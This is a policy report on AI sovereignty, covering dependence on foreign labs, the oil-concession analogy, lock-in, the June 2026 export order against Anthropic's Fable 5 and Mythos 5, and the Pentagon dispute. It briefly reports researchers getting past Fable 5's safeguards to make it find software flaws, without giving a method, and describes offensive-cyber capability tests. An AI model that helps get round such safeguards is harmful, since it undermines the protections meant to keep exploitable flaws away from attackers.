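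Early warning about dangerous capabilities gets less attention than jobs or data centres, but it may be the hardest of the five to obtain without a lab's help. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest succeeded six or seven times in ten. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but the institutes ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required the labs' cooperation. A government without that cooperation could still have tested Kimi K3, but it would have known less about what the best closed models could do.

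### A layered strategy for small and middle powers

Woodward and Rogoyski agree that most states shouldn't try to train frontier models, but they don't think a contract with a lab is enough. They propose several layers of protection, so that losing a supplier would reduce a country's capability without eliminating it.

The first layer is diplomatic. Governments should negotiate guarantees of access like those they seek for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. Small states have the least control over this layer. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs, but Rwanda has nothing comparable to bargain with. Promises may not be enough even between close allies. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could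 deny it GPS in a crisis.

Local inference, which means running models for sensitive work on computers the country controls, is more feasible for a government. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it costs between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback.

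The fallback has to be ready before an emergency. A government should store the weights itself, because a download site can close as suddenly as a lab's service, and it should regularly practise switching over. It also needs enough hardware; Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run Kimi K3. Adapting an open model to a national language costs only single-digit millions of dollars, so fairly poor countries can afford this part of the strategy.

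Countries that can't afford the hardware alone can pool their money. The EU plans four or five shared sites with about 100,000 AI chips each, and India has a supercomputer that uses Emirati money and American chips. Pooling lowers each member's cost, but the members must agree on who gets priority when demand is high.

The remaining layers are talent and basic cyber security. Countries need people who can evaluate and operate models, and need to give them reasons to stay. Independent testing and a supply of skilled staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country with little money will almost certainly gain more protection from fixing known flaws and managing passwords properly than from training a model, because AI-assisted attackers still rely mostly on familiar weaknesses.

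Britain is already following much of this strategy. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, it tests frontier models, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Even a rich country with strong research can buy most of the layers and still depend on Washington for the newest models.

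Woodward and Rogoyski published their article without peer review, and their cost estimates are rough orders of magnitude. But the gap they describe is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong. Many states that could never keep paying for frontier training could afford a programme in the tens or hundreds of millions.

### Does a country need frontier models?

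For many purposes, a country without a deal would not have to train a frontier model, although the cost comparison assumes it would. A health ministry that wants to answer patients' questions in a local language could adapt an open-weight model for a few million dollars. The lab's offer should then be compared with that option on price, quality and support, rather than with the billions needed for frontier training.

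India's recent models fit this reasoning. EKA-1, which Financial Express reported on in November 2026, has 26 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than a hundred times as many. Krishnan values the small Indian models because organisations can run them on computers with no internet connection. Much routine cyber defence, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, doesn't need the best model.

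The case for frontier access is strongest where a country faces an opponent. A bank may lose a great deal if its attackers have a better model than its defenders, while a school loses little if its tutoring software is a year behind. The tests of Kimi K3 suggest that open models still lag on security tasks. In a separate test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, whereas the most capable closed models did so on about twenty.

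Governments may be least willing to use foreign models in these fields. *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that India may ask its defence and aerospace sectors to prefer domestic models and avoid foreign frontier systems. India would then give up the most capable tools where they could matter most, because it considers dependence on a foreign supplier the greater danger.

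## The view that deals deepen dependence

A data centre can be located in a country and hold its citizens' data while a foreign company decides which model runs there. Critics say that technology companies sell this arrangement as "sovereign AI", a contested label for AI that a country controls to some degree through data, hardware, models or rules. They argue that the buyer only appears to have control and finds it harder each year to leave. *Who Can Change Course* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, notes that a state can keep legal authority over a service and still be unable in practice to change provider without disrupting it.

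Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Sales under that label now reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

### The oil comparison

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare today's deals with the terms on which British and American companies produced oil in the Middle East before the host states nationalised the industry. They begin with four meanings of sovereignty from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, including data. Domestic sovereignty is effective authority inside the country, and Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion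 of outsiders from that authority. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. A government can have one of these without the others, so a company can supply one kind, for example by storing data locally, and advertise it as sovereignty in general.

Oil-producing states had recognition and borders but little control over their main industry. A concession gave a foreign company exclusive rights over a large territory for decades. Persia's 1901 concession covered most of the country for sixty years and promised the government 16 per cent of the net profits, which the company calculated. When Iranians protested, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, answered with new royalty formulas. The government could bargain over the numbers, but every formula assumed that the company would keep controlling the oil. Yew and colleagues take this point from the historian Katayoun Shafiee.

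Reliance on foreign expertise also limited host states' control. British oil companies' training programmes made workers more productive but did not produce experts who could run the industry. Engineering and research stayed abroad. New contracts in the 1970s gave host states more formal ownership, but a state that couldn't examine a company's operations had only token authority over it.

The companies also controlled refining and sales, and Iranians complained of paying exorbitant prices for products made from their own oil. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, it gained the wells and the huge refinery at Abadan, but a British-led boycott kept most of its oil off the world market. Two years later a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister who had nationalised the industry, and foreign companies soon returned.

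Yew and colleagues find parallels with the oil industry at each layer of AI. Governments provide land and electricity for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia calls the arrangement a partnership, as Aramco did in Saudi Arabia when it was an American company. Cloud companies offer "sovereignty controls" such as encryption. Like the oil royalty formulas, these controls settle a technical question, in this case who can read the data, but leave the American company in charge of the system. At the model layer, a country's language data can go abroad and come back as a product the country has to pay for.

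People who label this data often earn little. Scale AI, which has supplied Google and Meta, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language. But this evidence is about the industry's supply chain, and the labs' published agreements with governments don't cover such work.

An earlier essay, *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), compares AI deals to the railways and ports that European companies built in the nineteenth century under build-operate-transfer schemes, often where their governments wanted influence. Unlike those schemes, a software subscription does not end with a transfer of ownership. The customer keeps paying, and the supplier can switch the product off remotely. The essay also warns that Nvidia could use local language data to improve its other models, but gives no example of this happening.

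### Oil lies in the ground, model weights do not

Yew and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison. Oil companies came for something the host already had, while AI companies come to sell something. Oil also exists only in certain places, whereas a data centre can go almost anywhere with enough power. They reply that selling can hide what a company takes from the host, such as electricity and data.

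The first difference leaves a country that hosts AI infrastructure in a weaker position than an oil state. An oil state could nationalise the industry and still have the oil, even if selling it was difficult. If the UAE seized the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, it would get buildings and chips that lose value within a few years. It would have no right to OpenAI's weights, and even if it copied them from the machines, it would receive no newer models or replacement chips.

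In other ways, AI customers are better off than countries that granted oil concessions. A concession shut out rival companies for decades, but Singapore has signed with several labs. A country can also supply the same data more than once, which it can't do with oil. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Iceland provided data to OpenAI in return for access, in a partnership to preserve the Icelandic language. Iceland could offer the same data to other labs unless its contract forbids this.

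A commentary in Fortune (2025) rejects the comparison with oil because AI, "unlike oil or steel", depends on global flows of data, chips, software and talent. But oil states also depended on foreign tankers, engineers and buyers, as Iran discovered in 1951. The larger problem with the comparison is that most countries in these deals resemble oil importers more than oil producers. Importers protect themselves by using several suppliers and keeping a reserve. Stored open-weight models can serve as a reserve that doesn't run out with use, although they become outdated.

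A government that can't inspect an AI system or run it without the supplier is in much the same position as an oil ministry that couldn't check the oil company's books. The history of training and contracts in the oil industry is therefore a better guide to the AI deals than the history of oil as a resource.

### Sovereignty products, layer by layer

Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed the main sovereignty products of five American companies up to June 2026. The table summarises what a buyer gains from each type of product and what it still depends on.

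| Product | Control gained | Dependence that stays or moves |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: Nvidia's "AI factories" | Hardware inside the country, often run by a national telecoms company | Nvidia's chips and software, and American export controls |
| Cloud with added controls: Microsoft, Google | Local processing of data; with Microsoft, the customer can hold the encryption keys | The American company still owns and runs the cloud |
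| Cloud run by a local partner: Microsoft, Google | A local company manages access under local law | The partner relies on American technology |
| European Sovereign Cloud: AWS | Separate infrastructure, with staff who live in the EU | AWS, Amazon's cloud business, owns it through German subsidiaries |
| Disconnected cloud: Microsoft, Google, AWS | Cleared local staff can keep it running when outside connections fail | The supplier's technology, with some doubt about how isolated the systems are |
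| Models: OpenAI | ChatGPT adapted to the country, local data storage and sometimes local compute | OpenAI keeps the weights, and the customer can't inspect or modify the underlying model |

An AI factory is a ready-made data centre for AI, which Nvidia says it can sometimes deliver in 90 days. The survey found such projects in 25 countries, including Ecuador and Vietnam. They give many local developers their first access to advanced chips. But a customer that later wants chips from AMD or Intel may have to rewrite much of its software.

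The cloud products are mainly a response to the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Microsoft and AWS have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies they think such an order is possible. In France, the defence company Thales has majority control of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. That gives France more legal protection than a data centre owned by Google would, but S3NS still needs Google's software.

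OpenAI is more candid about what it sells. Its models are proprietary, and it has said it isn't trying to help countries own their own models. The survey counted 18 initiatives under OpenAI's country programmes in June 2026. About half involved Stargate data centres, and six were only about education. OpenAI's own total in January was lower, probably because the survey also counted the newer education and European schemes.

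Buying from a smaller local company often shifts the dependence to the suppliers of that company's chips or underlying model. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, wants to build an Australian model but relies on Nvidia's chips, and many national models elsewhere are adaptations of American open-weight ones. The survey used mostly public announcements, so it is better evidence of how companies designed their products than of what happens when a customer tries to leave.

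### How a country becomes tied to one supplier

In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay compares leaving a supplier to changing cable company, but for a country's entire AI infrastructure. Much of the difficulty comes from software. A ministry connects its databases to a lab's API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, then writes instructions for the model and tests the answers. A rival's model may accept the same requests but answer them differently, so officials have to repeat the tests. This may take days for a chatbot that answers simple questions, but a system that checks permit applications needs far more care. If the ministry has paid to adapt a closed model, it can't take the adapted weights to a new supplier.

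Dependence can also grow after the purchase. Singh and Sengupta point out that updates, feedback from users and links to outside services gradually change a model that originally met national requirements. Unless a government has its own staff to check each new version, the supplier's choices will slowly replace the government's.

Nvidia's NeMo, a set of tools for building models, is a free product that can lead to a paid one. Yew and colleagues report that developers can download it as open-source software but need a licence, starting at $4,500 per chip per year, to use it in a finished service. At that price, licences for a national data centre with 1,000 chips would cost $4.5 million a year. Yew and colleagues argue that by charging per chip, Nvidia uses its dominance in hardware to keep customers on its software.

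Training can accustom staff to one supplier's products. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and the more of their knowledge is specific to Nvidia's tools, the more it costs their employers to switch suppliers. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments measure how much knowledge a supplier passes on. They base this on a score that Aramco introduced after its nationalisation, which rates suppliers on training for Saudis, salaries paid to Saudis and research done in the kingdom. A host could ask a lab for similar figures and count training in general skills separately from training in the lab's own product.

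Power and land commit a country for longer than software does. A power station built for a data centre outlasts several generations of chips, so the host country needs a tenant willing to keep buying new ones. A country can still withdraw before construction begins. Scotland, for example, paused new hyperscale data centres in September 2026, which put 24 projects on hold, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026).

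Dependence on a technology company may be hardest to end when the company handles public data. The deals with frontier labs are too recent to show this, but Britain has longer experience with other American technology companies. In 2023 the National Health Service gave Palantir, a data analysis company, a seven-year contract, reportedly worth £330 million, to run a platform that brings the health service's data together. In June 2026 the House of Commons science committee urged the government to use a break clause in the contract, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026). The clause allows the government to leave in February 2027, but hospitals already use the platform in their daily work. The Next Web's *UK committee urges break clause on Palantir's £330M NHS data contract* notes that removing it would be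 costly and disruptive. The break clause is therefore much less useful to the government without a working replacement for the platform.

Yew and colleagues want contracts to treat data as an asset, including data that people generate by using an AI service. They base this on a 1962 United Nations resolution, which declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources and must exercise it for national development. A contract could then specify who may use the data and for what, so a government would know what it was giving away in exchange for a cheap licence.

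### Schools, tenders and national rules

Early deals have had their most visible influence in education. The deals with Estonia, El Salvador and Rwanda all provide for pupils or teachers to use a lab's products. People who learn on one product may prefer it later, as many office workers did with Microsoft's programs. But a government can adopt a lab's product without letting the lab decide what children learn. Google DeepMind's planned school version of Gemini, for example, is supposed to follow England's existing curriculum.

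The risk of dependence is clearer in procurement. In March 2026, the British tax authority awarded AWS, the only bidder, a ten-year contract worth about £472 million, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* (2026). The Commons committee blamed proprietary software and opaque contracts for tying the public sector to a few suppliers. It asked the government to change procurement law so that public bodies prioritise open-source tools. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, told Bloomberg that AWS and Microsoft may supply as much as 80 per cent of the government's cloud services but that officials don't know the exact figure, The Straits Times reported. Estimates of total spending also vary, from about £1 billion a year in The Straits Times to about £10 billion in Computer Weekly.

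This evidence is about cloud companies that have done business with governments for years. The closest case for a frontier lab is Anthropic, which signed a memorandum with the British government and later worked on the government's website assistant. The memorandum may have given Anthropic an unfair advantage, but Anthropic could also have won the work by making the best offer.

The critics' claim that deals rewrite national rules has much less documented support than their claim about lock-in. Emirati organisations accepted American security standards and audits in order to get advanced chips, but the US government set those terms. OpenAI cited regulation when it halted Stargate UK, which put pressure on ministers but doesn't show that they changed any rule in response. Nvidia lobbied Japan to generate more electricity for AI, Yew and colleagues report, and Google argued that the EU should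 encourage privacy technologies and require less disclosure about training data. Companies also lobby like this without signing agreements with governments, so these examples are weak evidence that deals change rules.

### Dependence as an ordinary cost of trade

Defenders of the deals compare AI to airliners and medicines, which many countries buy abroad because making everything at home would leave them poorer. Governments' own aims are often modest. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026) concludes that the idea of AI sovereignty comes mainly from a desire to manage dependence. Lawfare lists six goals of sovereign AI projects, including less reliance on a single provider, economic development and the preservation of national languages.

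Meinhardt and colleagues likewise call for "calibrating interdependence". They advise countries to build domestic capacity where it is critical and use foreign suppliers where that is efficient. This advice suits Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, which have all funded Stanford HAI. Landay is also a consultant to Google. But Meinhardt and colleagues criticise those companies' products in the same survey, and Stanford HAI says that funders don't influence its research.

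A buyer can estimate how much protection against a cut-off is worth. Suppose a ministry would lose £50 million if its supplier cut it off, and a backup that prevented the whole loss would cost £1 million a year. The backup would pay for itself if the chance of a cut-off was above 2 per cent a year. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to include the possible withdrawal of AI services in national risk registers and procurement terms, and operators of critical infrastructure to plan for it. A contract could also require the supplier to hand over data in a standard format and to help during a change of provider. If the supplier charges more for these terms, the buyer at least learns how much it costs to keep the option of switching.

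Some services don't need a foreign supplier. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI services ran on an organisation's own premises with modest computing power and funding. The technical lessons apply to other languages and countries, according to the paper. This supports diversification for ordinary public services, but it doesn't show that the same approach could replace a frontier model in cyber defence.

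Diversification works only if the suppliers' risks are separate. A government that buys from both OpenAI and Anthropic has protection against a price rise or a technical failure at one of them, but little against an American order like the one in June 2026. Adding a European supplier helps, unless that supplier uses an American cloud or needs more American chips.

Onwurah is sceptical that good purchasing alone can solve the problem. In *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, she argues that Britain can never become a sovereign digital state without domestic capability. Yet she told Bloomberg that Britain was unlikely to build a national competitor to the American cloud companies by itself and should work with France and Germany. Until such an alternative exists, even a careful buyer that knows exactly what its dependence costs may receive only one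 bid.

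## Who can cut off access

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep the models from foreigners, and the company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Until then, governments that had signed deals with American labs had faced the risk of such a cutoff only in theory. Labs also refuse customers for their own reasons, as one did with the Pentagon.

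### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards to get the model to point out flaws in software. The US government learned of their report. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or a second model to any foreign person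 anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The department informs one company that it needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours, but its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

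Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the weakness was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company refused. A senior official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", IAPP reported. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that older models, including some from rivals, could find the same flaws. The company ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

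On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the order, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first for this limited group, while Fable 5, the general version, remained unavailable. On 30 June the department withdrew the whole order, and Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed this. Fable 5 returned the next day.

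Anthropic had made concessions by then. It had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant allocation of compute. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

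Washington's influence also outlasted the order. On the day the department withdrew it, Anthropic was still working with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5. Officials sometimes made requests without issuing an order, as when they asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A foreign government left off such a list has no formal decision to challenge.

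### Who lost access and who kept it

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and all of them lost access. Allies got no exemption, and when the British government asked for one, it was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but this close relationship with the lab did not protect the country against the lab's home government. The European Union therefore took its case to the White House.

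ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a working service, although The Next Web also lists it among the organisations that the order cut off. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic decided at the end of May to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the two sides were still settling the terms of "future access".

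Some organisations kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in April. Dragos, an industrial security company, and Cisco, a network company, both confirmed that they could still use it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). This is probably because the Commerce Department's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

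The damage is hard to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that customers whose software switched automatically to the newest model were particularly exposed. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly any ministry could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was available as a substitute. The harm would be far greater if a tax office lost a model it had used for two years and had no older version to return to.

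Customers had little claim against Anthropic. Under most AI suppliers' standard terms, a government order often counts as force majeure, an event outside the supplier's control that excuses it from providing the service. The customer usually still has to pay, according to Solicitors Journal (2026), which draws on a study of these terms from Queen Mary University of London. One customer, a legal technology company called Legion LegalTech that has employees in Canada, instead sued the US government on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the order.

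### Is answering a prompt an export?

American export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country, as well as technology that a foreigner receives inside it, which counts as an export to that person's home country. Chips and model weights fit these rules fairly well. A hosted model doesn't, because the weights stay on the lab's servers when somebody in Paris sends it a question and gets an answer. According to Tech Policy Press, the rules deal with discrete transfers of an item between parties, while a hosted model is a continuous service.

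The Commerce Department's past advice counts against the order. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2016 the department added that potential access alone does not count as releasing technology.

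Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using an AI model to receiving ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Showing a foreigner in the United States controlled source code can be an export, but giving the same person object code is not, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct some of the source from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of learning something from a model's answers should make access to the model one.

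Congress also seems to have doubted that the department had power over remote access to controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had it, though legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove uncertainty.

The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gains some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing this, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that access gives nothing away.

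Rozenshtein suggests another justification. The law's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, and some of a model's answers might contain such information. This could justify controlling those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that the lab's filters can't reliably stop them, which the two sides disputed.

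Another weakness was that the order cited a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about those services, but finds no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner.

A court might therefore reject the theory. That ruling would give host governments only limited protection, because Congress could grant the missing authority and a lab may comply with an informal request. An order also takes effect at once, while a lawsuit can last for months.

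Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers also lost Fable 5. But a European hospital or bank that depends on a model has to plan for losing it whatever the reason, and the department had published no criteria that would help predict the next order.

How long Washington can keep its power to cut off access depends partly on open-weight models. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because the knowledge spread and people could copy the software freely. A hosted model is much easier to control, since the lab can refuse any request. Open-weight models are more like the encryption software, but countries that count on new Chinese ones as a backup also depend on the Chinese government.

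### When the lab decides

ENISA's wait for Mythos continued after the American order. The agency got Mythos 5 only in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and more than three months after the company agreed in principle to give it access. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also has strong cyber capabilities, within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

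Anthropic's choices explain only part of the difference. The EU first had to set up secure arrangements for using the model, and the American order then interrupted the process. Thirty members of the European Parliament also called for ENISA to get access, and on 2 August the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable. The European Commission has not said whether this political pressure changed Anthropic's mind. OpenAI's speed suggests that a lab can move quickly when it wants to, though OpenAI had the advantage of coming second, after ENISA had spent months preparing.

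Other restrictions are permanent. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred any company more than half owned by businesses based in China, wherever the company is located. No American law required a ban that broad. Many suppliers publish an online list of countries where customers may use their products and reserve the right to change it during a contract. A government that signs standard terms could therefore lose a service if the supplier removes its country from the list.

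A lab may also stop providing access for financial reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the labs as commercially fragile because the labs borrow and spend far ahead of their earnings. They expect another company to buy a failing lab rather than let it disappear, but the new owner might not keep the same products and prices or serve the same countries.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's hardest fight over terms of use has been with the US government. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

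On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March. Contractors could then no longer use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, but the department gave its own offices 180 days to remove them, even though it had enormous resources and a strong wish to leave. A small ministry that lost its supplier without warning would need a replacement much sooner.

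Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each in a separate court. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The court found that openly enforcing the limits in a contract was neither sabotage nor subversion. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public views, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

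The second law covers anyone who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that designation two to one. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials dislike.

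Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the second designation remains in force. It applies to Pentagon work and doesn't bar the company from working with the rest of the federal government.

This is the clearest case of a lab following its own policy against its home government's wishes. It is incomplete evidence that labs are quasi-state actors, because Anthropic was resisting a domestic customer rather than choosing between foreign countries. Anthropic also lost that customer as a result.

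Foreign governments could borrow the majority's reasoning. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the restrictions into Claude and could in theory change the model with an update, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the Pentagon's version after delivery. By that standard, every government that uses a lab's hosted model has a supply chain risk. The National Law Review commentary suggests that even an ordinary software company could count as one, just because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

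### Four parties that can interrupt a service

| Party | Means | Speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | A licence requirement or an informal request | Hours | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Lab | Closes accounts, changes its list of countries, withdraws a model | Minutes to hours once it decides | Anthropic's worldwide shutdown on the evening of the order |
| Data-centre operator | Cuts power, network connections or hosting | Probably minutes at a single site | None known in the labs' deals |
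| Host government | Bans the service, blocks it or closes the site | Hours to days | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. A host government can therefore force a lab to negotiate by interrupting its service. It can also keep a model out, but it has no comparable way to make an unwilling lab provide one.

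Data-centre operators matter less for access deals. If one site fails, the lab can send requests to another, provided it has spare capacity and the contract lets data leave the country. An infrastructure deal gives the operator more power. At Stargate UAE, both planned operators, OpenAI and Oracle, have the same home government, though the Emirati side could presumably close the site too.

### What a contract can do

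A large customer can often negotiate better terms than the standard ones. Solicitors Journal suggests proper notice of any restriction, a duty on the supplier to look for ways around it, and quick resumption of service once the law allows. It also recommends a right to leave without penalty if the model becomes unavailable. The supplier could also agree to find out whether its product needs an export licence and to obtain one. These terms would all help the customer if a lab changed its list of countries or retired an old model.

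A requirement to give notice would have achieved almost nothing in June, however, because the order applied as soon as Anthropic received it. A refund would also have been small. The interruption lasted about eighteen days, roughly 5 per cent of a year, so a government paying £1 million a year for Fable 5 would have recovered about £50,000 under a proportional formula. If the outage had stopped an important public service, the losses could have been many times larger.

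A clause that guarantees a fallback model is more useful, as long as the customer has already tested the fallback. In June, customers of Fable 5 could move to Opus 4.8, but both models came from Anthropic, so an order against the whole company would have cut off both. Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy would guard against that by including a second supplier and an open-weight fallback.

Running a model locally protects a country from losing access only if the country also controls the weights. The June order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it, so the lab would have had to withhold Fable 5 from foreigners even if it had moved the model to a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Singapore.

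A contract cannot oblige a lab to break its home government's law, and a court would be unlikely to enforce a clause that required it. The parties can only decide in advance who bears the loss if access is cut off. A government that wants a real assurance of access has to seek it from Washington, which refused even Britain an exemption in June.

### The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

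The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic (Mayer Brown, *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act*, 2026). The proposal therefore responded to a general fear of dependence, but the order gave its supporters a new argument. After the order, President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

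The act is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity over five to seven years and to steer public buyers towards services that foreign governments can't easily control. It would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. According to Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026), the first requires only that data stay in European data centres. The second rules out remote shutdown by countries outside the EU. The third requires a provider based and controlled in the EU, with staff who are European nationals, and the fourth is stricter.

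The Commission expects about 70 per cent of government data to need only the first level, 20 per cent the second and 9 per cent the third. If that is right, most of this data would be held in services with no guarantee against a foreign shutdown. That may be reasonable for a museum's website but would be much less so for a hospital. The result will depend on how officials classify each service.

The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. In November the two members leading on it in Parliament presented their draft changes. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, said that Europe's critical systems run on other people's technology and that "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The two members want companies in critical sectors such as energy and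 transport to assess whether their most important activities need the second level or higher, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

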